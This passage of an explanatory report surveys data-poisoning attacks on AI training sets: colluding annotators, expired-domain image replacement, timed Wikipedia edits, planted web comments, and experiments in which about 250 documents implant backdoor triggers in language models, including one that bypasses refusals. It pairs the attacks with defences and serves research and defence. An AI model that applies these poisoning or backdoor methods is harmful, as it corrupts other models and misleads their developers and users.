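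Reviewing split votes works better. With five honest annotators, the vote is three to two on 8.1% of items. When 20% of annotators collude, the vote is three to two on about 41% of the items they target, and these narrow votes produce 83% of the wrong labels on those items. If an expert settles every narrow vote correctly, the share of targeted items with a wrong label falls from 13.8% to 2.4%. This requires reviewing about 8% of the dataset. It doesn't work against a group that can cast four or five of the votes on an item, which is another reason to assign items at random.

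Rizoiu and colleagues discarded an item if fewer than five of its eight annotators agreed. That makes sense for honest confusion, which was their concern, but four colluding annotators could use the rule to remove an accurate item without winning the vote. If they did this only to favourable items about one company, the remaining data would be biased even though every label was correct.

Expert reviewers help least with matters of opinion, where there is no clear error to correct. They may also be contractors, as on OpenAI's projects, so a saboteur could apply for that job too.

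### Honest disagreement

Agreement rules can't distinguish a colluder from an honest person with an unusual view. Suppose 20% of annotators sincerely find a certain kind of joke abusive. They agree with everyone else on most items and consistently disagree on one subject, which is the same pattern as in the collusion example. A filter strict enough to remove the colluders would also remove these honest annotators. If they stay, they will hold a majority on only about 6% of five-person panels (more if some of the others mislabel the joke by accident), so the dataset will usually record the joke as harmless.

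The Brexit dataset shows how this could affect a minority opinion. Pro-Brexit texts had the lowest agreement of the three classes, at 62.3% before Rizoiu and colleagues discarded disputed items and 72.0% afterwards. They attribute this to workers having seen fewer examples of pro-Brexit language. Discarding disputed items therefore probably removed a larger share of pro-Brexit texts than of neutral ones, in a dataset where only 225 of 5,024 texts were pro-Brexit. Workers who were good at recognising such texts may also have lost points for disagreeing with workers who were worse at it.

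One response is to keep the disagreement in the data. Liao and colleagues, whose system cancels likely dissenting votes, acknowledge that such votes may contain useful information. A developer can record that 80% of annotators found a joke harmless and 20% did not, rather than simply labeling it harmless, and train the model to predict those shares. The developer can then decide openly how much weight to give the minority, instead of letting majority voting discard its labels unnoticed.

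Training on the vote shares also limits what colluders can achieve, though it doesn't remove their votes. In the earlier example, they raise the expected share of wrong answers on a targeted item from 10% to 28%. That is sometimes enough to reverse the label under majority voting, but a model trained on the shares learns a distorted probability that still favours the right answer. The distortion matters more if a later stage of training exaggerates small differences, as reinforcement learning can do with preference data.

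Keeping the individual votes also lets a developer correct the labels later. If a developer stores each answer with an account code and later discovers that 40 accounts belonged to one group, it can delete their answers and recalculate the labels without paying for the work again. A developer who kept only the final labels could not tell which ones those accounts had decided.

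## Web content that changes after a dataset is indexed

Image datasets collected from the web usually rely on captions that website owners wrote for their readers, rather than labels from annotators. Many are distributed datasets, which list the images' URLs instead of storing the images. This allows split-view poisoning, in which an attacker replaces an image after the maintainer has listed its URL.

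The simplest method is to buy an expired domain. A domain is a website's name, such as example.com, which its owner leases for a limited period. If the owner stops paying, anyone can register the domain and choose which pictures later users of the dataset download from the old addresses.

### How much of a dataset is for sale

Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten image datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable only if a registrar, a company that sells domains, had it on sale. They left out domains held by speculators, because buying those is often slow and expensive.

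They then estimated how many pictures an attacker could control by buying the cheapest domains per picture first. These are some of their results, including one dataset from 2023 that they added later:

| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Pictures an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
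| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% |

At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) would have cost no more than $60 a year.

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones can be vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

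### Who would have received the poison

An attacker would gain little by buying these domains if everyone already had a copy of the pictures. To find out whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets and recorded the requests to those domains over twelve months. Their server answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error, so they didn't poison anything, and each site had a notice offering to return the domain to its former owner.

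The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on the six domains, including at least one from each. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for these pictures. More than 800 downloads met these conditions in six months. The true number was probably higher, because the conditions exclude people who used several network addresses or downloaded only part of a large dataset.

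The researchers also searched for earlier attacks by looking for domains that had changed owners and whose pictures had changed since the dataset's release. In CC-3M they checked every domain with more than ten pictures and found one match, a domain bought by a speculator who was returning an advert for every picture requested. They also examined a few thousand domains from LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. This is reasonable evidence that no large attack on these two datasets had happened by August 2022, but the search could easily have missed an attack that used a handful of small domains.

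The advert is still bad training data, because a downloader would pair it with a caption about something else. *LEMoN* (2024), which presents a method for finding mismatched pictures and captions, lists pictures that changed after indexing as one cause of the mismatches it found. Split-view contamination therefore happens by accident, though nobody seems to have confirmed a deliberate case.

### What replaced pictures do to a model

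The attacker can't change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether replacing only the pictures could affect a model. They used an OpenCLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each possible class and choosing the closest match. If a picture repeatedly appears with captions that mention an unrelated class, the model can learn to put the picture in that class.

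The researchers searched LAION-400M for images with suitable captions on domains that an attacker could buy for a total of $1,000. They replaced those images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model assign a chosen image to the class the attacker wanted in 60% of trials.

A second test targeted the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, aiming to make it classify a chosen picture as unsafe. The test used captions of pictures that the dataset had marked as unsafe, and with 1,000 replacements the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker could use this method to get a harmless picture blocked.

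These results suggest that the attack is affordable, but the $60 figure can understate its cost. The cheapest 41,000 pictures will have captions on many subjects, and an attacker needs captions that suit the target. The training tests had a budget of $1,000, and each attack affected only one chosen picture. Changing how a model responds to a whole category, such as every photograph of a politician, might require many more replacements.

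### Checking each picture against a hash

Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash for each picture. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With a good method such as SHA-256, changing even one pixel produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. The downloader calculates the hash of each picture it receives and keeps the picture only if that hash matches the published one.

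Checking a downloaded picture against its hash detects any replacement made after the maintainer calculated the hash, whether the attacker bought the domain or broke into the website. If the attacker replaced the picture earlier, the poisoned version will match the hash, so maintainers should calculate the hash when they first collect each picture.

A hash check also rejects pictures that have changed for innocent reasons, and websites often resize pictures or compress them further. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of CC-3M with a new download in 2023. Of the original 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 62% of the pictures still available.

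That is a large loss for a dataset in which $1,000 would have bought control of about 2,600 pictures. Yet 1,000 pictures were enough to attack a dataset more than a hundred times larger, so ignoring those 2,600 would be risky too. A developer with billions of pictures can probably discard the ones that don't match without much harm, but in a small collection on a specialised subject, discarding them might do more damage than the attack it prevents.

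About five months after LAION-400M's release, Carlini and colleagues found that 175 million of its pictures differed at least slightly from the originals. Their comparison was sensitive enough to pick up many trivial changes, but a hash check is even stricter.

A perceptual hash tolerates small changes because it describes roughly how a picture looks. One simple version shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average. Resizing the picture barely affects the result. However, very different pictures can share the same pattern, so an attacker can calculate the original's hash and make small adjustments to a poisoned picture until its hash matches. Perceptual hashes therefore help recognise innocent changes but give little protection against deliberate attacks.

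A better compromise might combine exact hashes with the test that Carlini and colleagues used to search for past attacks. A developer could accept every picture with a matching hash, and accept a changed picture only if its domain has had the same owner since the dataset's release. This would recover many of the resized pictures while blocking changed pictures from newly bought domains. It would still miss hacked websites and owners who turned malicious, and checking ownership records for millions of domains would take considerable work.

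### Which datasets have hashes in 2026

Carlini and colleagues report that the maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes after the researchers warned them. COYO-700M had only perceptual hashes when the researchers examined it. OBELISC and two other datasets from 2023 had no cryptographic hashes, even though these datasets were released after the first version of the study appeared.

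Re-LAION-5B, the revised version of LAION-5B with 5.5 billion pictures, does include hashes. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes each entry as the picture's address and a hash of the image file. LAION (2024), the nonprofit that maintains the dataset, states that it calculated the hashes in early 2023 in response to work by Carlini and colleagues. It had assembled the original dataset in the summer of 2022, so a picture replaced between then and early 2023 could have received a valid hash.

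LAION's statement describes these as MD5 hashes, which are older and weaker than SHA-256. An attacker can make two files with the same MD5 hash, but only by preparing both. Matching the hash of somebody else's picture is much harder, and nobody has published a practical way to do it. MD5 should therefore stop a person who buys a domain after LAION calculated the hashes, but it might not stop a website owner who prepared two matching pictures beforehand and swapped them later.

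CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion pictures from the DataComp research project, also provides a SHA-256 hash for each picture. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes the hash's purpose as "Safeguard for data poisoning". *How do data owners say no* (2025) reports that CommonPool had more than two million downloads by July 2025, though many of these may have been of the list of links and not the pictures.

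Hashes protect users only if the download program compares them. Most people seem to use img2dataset, a free program whose identifying label accounted for 77% of the traffic to the domains that Carlini and colleagues bought. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check SHA-256 hashes to the program. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the program calculates a SHA-256 hash of each picture by default but compares it with the published one only if the user turns that on. The page recommends the comparison to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it will reject some good pictures. DataComp's download instructions rely on img2dataset but don't specify whether the project's download script checks the pictures' hashes.

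PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes in 2022, but of the six popular download programs that Carlini and colleagues examined for each dataset, only one could check them. The simplest improvement would be for img2dataset to check hashes whenever a dataset supplies them and report how many pictures it rejected. Users who needed those pictures could then knowingly turn off the check.

Smaller projects still use address lists too. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a dataset distributed as addresses and labels. The project's downloader rejects incomplete files and error pages saved as images, and replaces dead links with others from the list. These checks confirm that a file arrived intact, but a complete picture from an attacker would pass them.

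Maintainers can avoid the problem altogether by storing copies of the pictures. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) does this for about 12 million pictures, which is possible because they are in the public domain. A maintainer who doesn't have the right to redistribute pictures can't easily do the same.

There is less evidence about video and audio. LAION's *News & releases* page lists LAION-DISCO-12M, a collection of 12 million links to YouTube samples. The links all point to YouTube's domain, which is unlikely to expire, and an uploader can delete a video but can't replace it with an entirely different one at the same address. A video dataset that links to thousands of independent websites would be as exposed as an image dataset.

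### Filters and new captions

Developers often discard pairs in which the picture and caption don't match. This may remove some replaced pictures, since the attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested rely on such pairs, but only if developers check the pictures they downloaded. DataComp supplies similarity scores that its maintainers calculated from the original pictures, and several of its standard filters use those scores. A replaced picture would keep the original's good score and pass. Developers can avoid this by recalculating the scores after downloading, which takes more computing time.

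Even with new scores, a quality filter won't necessarily catch poisoned data. *TraceGuard* (2026) distinguishes quality filtering from poison detection and cites attacks whose training examples look correct.

Some developers now replace the original captions with ones written by a model that has seen the pictures. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a project that did this for hundreds of millions of pictures. Recaptioning should make the attacks described above much harder. If someone puts a picture of a cat at an address whose old caption mentions a truck, the new caption will normally mention a cat, so an attacker would have to use a picture that also misled the captioning model.

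However, the project released only the new captions, so users must download the images from the original websites. If a domain gets a new owner after the model has written its captions, users could again receive mismatched pairs, unless they check the images against hashes from the captioning stage or write new captions themselves.

### Expired domains since 2022

The same project gives a recent but rough indication of how many domains have disappeared. By early April 2026 it had tried 371.8 million addresses from DataComp and downloaded 76.1% of the pictures. Another 2.9% of the addresses, or 10.9 million, failed because the lookup found no such domain name.

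This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Carlini and colleagues required four failed lookups over three months. A busy downloader can also produce false failures, and some missing domains won't be for sale. But an attacker could control 0.01% of the addresses tried by buying domains that hosted about one in 290 of the missing pictures. The attack therefore seems likely to still be affordable, although nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 price survey.

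Criminals already buy expired domains in large numbers for purposes other than poisoning. The security company Infoblox found that buyers register about 65,000 domains a day as soon as they expire, according to Compare the Cloud's *Expired Domains Have a Criminal Afterlife*. The buyers it traced use them for malware, scams, illegal streaming and gambling. They want domains that already have visitors and links from other sites, so they may outbid a poisoner for some of them. An old picture gallery with few visitors would attract them less but could still be useful for poisoning.

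These buyers could also poison datasets. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* describes a gambling group that in late 2025 began, in a single wave, using 405 of its domains to control malware. Infoblox estimated that these were about 4% of the group's domains, which implies a total of roughly 10,000. If any of those domains appear in an image dataset, the group could replace the pictures without buying anything else.

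## Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot

A bad edit to a Wikipedia article usually lasts only minutes, whereas someone who buys an expired domain can control its pictures for years. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker therefore makes the edit just before a program copies the article into a snapshot.

The attack works only if the attacker can predict when the program will copy the article and moderators take long enough to react that the edit is still live at that moment. It also requires that nobody correct the copy afterward.

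Wikipedia meets the last condition because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, it forbids crawlers from collecting the live site and instead offers regular snapshots, often called dumps. Datasets built from a snapshot inherit its errors. For example, some question-answering datasets store each answer as a query to a database derived from Wikipedia, so one bad edit in that database could produce wrong answers for months.

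Models now get a much smaller share of their text directly from these snapshots. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later text collection, and a far smaller share of the Olmo 3 mixture. However, The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, notes that the encyclopedia's text may reach models more often through larger collections such as Common Crawl. Souly and colleagues also found that a small share can be enough to plant a backdoor.

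### Predicting when an article will be copied

In 2022, copying English Wikipedia took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, and each went through its own block of articles in order. An attacker therefore needed to know when a particular article would be copied, not just when the process started.

Wikipedia published the time of every edit, but not the time each article was copied. If a snapshot contains an article's edit from Monday but not its next edit, from Thursday, the program must have copied the article between the two. A range of several days is useless to an attacker, but each program copied its articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range considerably. Carlini and colleagues fitted a straight line through these ranges, and the resulting estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average.

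They then used each snapshot to predict the next, since the programs worked at a similar pace every time. Most predictions fell within about 30 minutes of the times they later worked out for the new snapshot. Adding the two errors, they estimated that an attacker could predict the true copying time to within an hour on average.

### How long bad edits last

To estimate how quickly moderators react, the researchers collected edits made from January 2021 to June 2022. They searched the comments that editors attach to their changes for phrases that usually mean someone is undoing an earlier edit. They assumed that each of these changes undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two.

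About half of the undone edits lasted less than five minutes, but about 32% lasted more than an hour and 10% more than a day. The true times are probably somewhat longer, because the undone edit was sometimes older than assumed. The figures also leave out bad edits that nobody undid. But editors also undo honest mistakes and changes they disagree with, and they may catch obvious vandalism faster than either.

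### The 6.5% estimate

A timed edit can fail if it comes after the program has copied the article, or so early that a moderator undoes it before the program arrives. The chance of success is therefore the chance that the edit comes before the copy, multiplied by the chance that it is still live when the program copies the article.

Carlini and colleagues used assumptions unfavorable to the attacker in this calculation. Suppose the edit records show that the program copied an article at some time between 14:00 and 15:00. An edit made at 13:50 counts as a success only if it stays live until 15:00, and a little under a third of undone edits last that long. An edit made at 14:10 counts as a failure, even though the program might not have copied the article until 14:45.

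The researchers tried making the edits at different intervals before or after the predicted copying time. With the best interval, edits across English Wikipedia had an average 6.5% chance of success. An edit made at a random moment and lasting 2.5 hours, the average in the study, would have had about a 0.7% chance of being live during one of the two copies made each month. By this conservative estimate, timing makes an edit about nine times as likely to get into a snapshot.

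The estimate is low in some respects because it uses the copying time least favourable to the attacker for each article and allows only one attempt. An attacker could restore an edit after a moderator removed it. But the estimate is also generous, because the researchers chose the best interval with hindsight and ignored Wikipedia's edit rate limits and its power to ban vandals. They acknowledge that these would probably prevent an attacker from reaching 6.5% of articles. The figure seems more useful as a rough minimum chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could poison.

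Nobody has publicly tested the complete attack. Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia because they thought it would be unethical to insert malicious edits to measure the response time. They told researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, who acknowledged the vulnerability before the study came out. Their estimate also covers only whether poisoned text reaches the snapshot. Graf and colleagues point out that this earlier work did not follow the text through the extraction and filtering that determine what enters a training set.

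### Why smaller editions are more exposed

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions, and 22 of them were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated chance of success ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The main reason is that their copying times are easier to predict. A small edition takes less time to copy, which leaves less room for error. It also changes less between snapshots, so the program copies it at a steadier pace. Spanish and Italian, two of the larger editions, had rates close to the English one. Slow moderation could add to the risk, because an attacker can choose a language with few moderators.

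A low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that an edition is safe. The estimates for the Slovak and Slovenian editions were very low, but people edit these editions less often, so the records give only a wide range for when each article was copied. The pessimistic method then counts most attempts as failures.

Models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia in languages other than English. Multilingual BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. Where little other text exists, a small amount of poison can be a large share of the data. Carlini and colleagues give the example of CC-100, a multilingual collection drawn from Common Crawl, where one extra megabyte of text would make up about 0.001% of the English portion but 9.1% of the portion in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya.

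### Copying articles in random order

One defence is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't tell when the program will copy a particular article. The attacker can then do no better than edit the article when the process starts and hope that the edit lasts until the program copies it. If copying takes 24 hours and moderators undo the edit after 2.5 hours, the chance that the program copies the edited version is 2.5/24, or about 10%. Carlini and colleagues conclude that random order would protect about 90% of articles. English Wikipedia already took nearly a day to copy, so the change would not have made its snapshots much slower.

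That figure looks slightly too high because it assumes every bad edit lasts the average time. In the same data, 10% of undone edits lasted more than a day, and all of them would get into the snapshot whatever the order. Some of the 22% that lasted between an hour and a day would too. Random order would therefore protect at most 89% of articles, and the true figure could easily be nearer 85%.

Random order would still cut an attacker's chance of success by roughly half to two-thirds. Without it, an attacker who edits an hour before the copy succeeds about 32% of the time. It would help less against someone who doesn't care which articles get through. If that person could make 100 bad edits without being blocked, 10 or more would probably end up in the snapshot. An attacker with Sybil accounts could also keep restoring an edit until the program had copied the article.

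### Holding a snapshot before release

The other defence is to copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections that moderators make in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues calculate that lengthening the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that moderators undo from 50% to 90%. Only corrections from trusted moderators should count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

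Delay seems the stronger defence, because it works even when the attacker knows the exact copying time. It also has little downside, since a model that takes weeks to train hardly benefits from text from the previous day.

A day may not be long enough on every site, though. A Wikimedia engineer who posts as xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, measured how long it took editors to undo 467 million edits across all of the foundation's wikis:

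| Time since the edit | Share of reverted edits already undone |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 55% |
| 7 days | 62% |
| 30 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 1 year | 87% |

These figures are much less encouraging than 90% in a day, but the two are not directly comparable, because the engineer counted every case in which a later version restored an article's exact earlier text. That includes a lot of routine maintenance. The 30 wikis where the largest share of reversions came in a later month than the original edit were all editions of Wiktionary, a dictionary. On most of them the share was above 96%, which looks more like automated maintenance than slow removal of vandalism.

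Wikimedia's own analysts face a similar problem when they study reverted edits. In *Fix risk observatory dashboard*, a task on Wikimedia's public tracker, Phabricator, one of them asks whether a system could wait about a month before judging whether an edit had survived. Another, an engineer, acknowledges that edits from the last day of a monthly export are not yet "settled", and suggests waiting until editors have made 99% of the reversions they are likely to make. By the engineer's figures, that would take more than a year, so some bad edits will remain after any practical delay.

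### Wikimedia's exports in 2026

Wikimedia has changed its export system since 2022, but apparently not to prevent poisoning. In January 2026 it decided to publish a new type of export alongside the old ones, and to produce both once a month instead of twice (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, also on Wikimedia Phabricator, gives the purpose as guaranteeing a reliable service and retiring part of the old system. Wikimedia has shown no public sign of adopting random order or a holding period.

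Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes a central table that holds the current text of every page and is updated daily. A monthly job turns stored text like this into files, so the new exports don't depend on a program that visits articles one by one. In a test of the export that includes every past edit, the job took about 26 hours for English Wikipedia and less than an hour for the Korean edition, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*.

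Whether this makes frontrunning harder depends on when each page's text becomes final, which Wikimedia doesn't appear to have specified. If the job reads one fixed version of the table, all articles in an edition share a single cut-off. An attacker would then have to predict one time instead of one for each article, which might well be easier.

Many AI developers probably still use a file from the old system. Wikipedia's database download page recommends a file of current articles without discussion pages as "probably what you want". A Wikimedia engineer wrote in early 2026 that there was "no plan to remove" the old system's version of the articles file. But the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now directs users of the old text exports to the new ones, so the old file may become less important.

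The 2022 measurements therefore only partly describe the current system. The three conditions for the attack still seem to hold, since the exports follow a regular schedule, moderators still need time to revert edits, and a published file doesn't change. But the 6.5% estimate depends on copying times and reversion speeds that nobody appears to have measured again in the same way, and it doesn't apply to the new exports, which use a different process. Monthly publication gives an attacker half as many opportunities, though a poisoned snapshot would remain the latest for twice as long.

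Wikimedia now includes SHA-256 hashes with each new export as a security feature, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* explains. But the hashes can't reveal a bad edit already in the text when Wikimedia made the file.

### What developers can do themselves

Developers can apply a delay themselves without waiting for Wikimedia to add one. The full-history exports contain every public version of each article, so a developer could use the newest version that is at least a month old and that nobody has since reverted. The text would be slightly out of date, and the developer would have to process several terabytes of revision history.

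*WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how people edit French Wikipedia, shows one way to filter out vandalism that editors have already undone. Its creators compared a hash of each version with those of the 15 before it. If two matched, an editor had restored the earlier text, so they excluded the restoration and everything in between from their record of changes. This method alone wouldn't stop frontrunning, because an edit made just before the export has not been undone yet. The developer also has to ignore the most recent versions.

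Another option is the foundation's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise. *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a score, supplied with each version of an article, that estimates how likely editors are to undo that version. A customer can keep the previous text when the score is high and wait for the next version. The service also marks articles less than 90 days old that no experienced editor has reviewed. These signals should help against crude vandalism, but a plausible false sentence with a respectable-looking source would probably get a low score.

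### Edits that nobody reverts

Random order and delay both rely on somebody noticing the bad edit. Neither stops a change that looks acceptable to moderators, and an attacker who can make such a change doesn't need to time it. The defences also fail if the moderators can't be trusted, as when a small group took control of the Serbo-Croatian editions.

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied a campaign of edits that followed Wikipedia's rules. A group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians had made 125 edits to 115 articles, adding sourced information about animal welfare to pages on subjects such as fast-food chains and politicians. The information was factual, so this was advocacy rather than an attack, but a dishonest group could use the same approach to add subtle falsehoods or a misleading selection of facts.

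The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on 118 passages from these edits and 118 unrelated passages from Wikipedia. They then estimated how much each passage had affected the model's predictions on 80 questions about animal welfare. They did this five times with the passages in different orders, and each time the ten most influential passages all came from the campaign. On general questions about the same companies and people, only four to six of the top ten came from the campaign, about what chance would produce. The edits that most consistently ranked near the top contained specific commitments, organisations and dates.

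This is weak evidence that 125 edits would change a commercial chatbot. Text from the campaign made up half of the training data, but it would be a tiny fraction of pretraining data. The other half covered unrelated subjects, so almost any text about animal welfare would probably have outperformed it. Brazilek and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured how well the model predicts text, not how a chatbot responds to users. A greater worry for Wikipedia is that edits like these can stay in place for years and enter successive snapshots.

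### Common Crawl as a harder target

Common Crawl also publishes snapshots about once a month, but a short-lived edit is less likely to get into one because its crawler doesn't work through a fixed list of articles in a known order. Of the 3.15 billion pages it collected in one two-week crawl in 2022, 1.3 billion were at addresses it had not visited in any earlier crawl. An attacker would have to guess whether and when the crawler would visit a page.

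Carlini and colleagues found that a single domain received more than 90% of the crawler's recorded visits to the expired domains they had bought. The "not found" errors that their server returned may have made the crawler less likely to go back to the others.

Timing matters much less to someone who owns a website, because no moderator will remove the poison. The owner can also add links that lead the crawler to more pages. Someone who plants a comment on another person's site has less control, but the comment may stay there for months if the site's owner doesn't check.

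## Text planted on ordinary web pages

Someone without a website can still get text into Common Crawl by commenting on one of the millions of pages that allow it. Whether comments are a practical way to poison a model depends on how many of them end up in a training set and how much poisoned text it takes to change the model's behaviour. Researchers have measured both, but with different kinds of poison, so the two results are hard to combine.

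### From comment box to training set

Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for public comments with a method they call HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the planted text got through the step before:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first, they searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl for signs of a comment system. In saved copies of pages with comments, they then replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Finally, they ran these pages through the text extraction program and filters used for Olmo 3.

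| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes general rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them, and the inclusion probability is 0.13%. To get 250 comments into the training set, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Most of those pages have nowhere to leave a comment. An attacker who first found pages with comments would need about 6,300.

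Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is a larger share than Wikipedia's share of Olmo's pretraining documents (0.067%). The comparison is a little misleading because an attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page in Common Crawl that has comments.

Whether a page passes the filters depends mostly on the content around the comment. Pages with their original comments passed all three filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The researchers had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the revised comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. An attacker gains little by revising a comment, but the filters do little to stop a false comment on a good page. A page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored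 nearly 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

The estimate is probably too high for an attacker without accounts. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted them from unregistered visitors. If those pages pass filtering as often as the rest, an attacker limited to them would have to try more than 800,000 random pages. The simulation also assumed that each comment is published and stays up until the crawler arrives, so it leaves out moderators and spam protection. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test installations of WordPress, because a live test could have harmed real sites and their users.

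They also tested only one set of filters, and a company's crawler and filters may behave differently. Removing duplicate documents made no difference in their test. The Olmo team's method of removing repeated passages might stop identical comments, but an attacker could cheaply vary the wording with a language model.

A real attacker wouldn't choose pages at random. Graf and colleagues note that developers who publish their sources and filters also make it easier for attackers to work out which sites are likely to survive filtering.

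### Why adverts don't work

Anyone can buy automatically placed adverts on thousands of sites without each owner's approval, but the adverts' content doesn't reach the extracted text because Common Crawl saves a page before the scripts that load them run. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advert.

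Some crawlers run a page's scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages in a program that does this. Most slots then filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another site, whose contents browsers keep separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was either Google's suggested topics or stray code. The study left out sponsored articles and adverts that a site places itself. A crawler could read many of these, but the site's owner has to accept them, so they are hard to place on thousands of sites.

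### How many documents a backdoor needs

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more data, as developers usually do, using about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs.

Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They measured it by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A perplexity increase of 50 after the trigger was enough to make the text noticeably worse.

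The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.00016% of its data, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text did not protect them.

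Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw. The model needed more poisoned examples when many arrived in the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each update. The researchers suspect a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

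Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones required. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Reaching 80% success took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, mattered much more than dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

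The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, in which n is the total number of examples and m is the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

With no poisoned examples, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent, which moves the success rate towards 100%. Under this formula, enlarging the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, but this one illustrates why they call the number "near-constant" rather than constant.

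### Later tests of the fixed number

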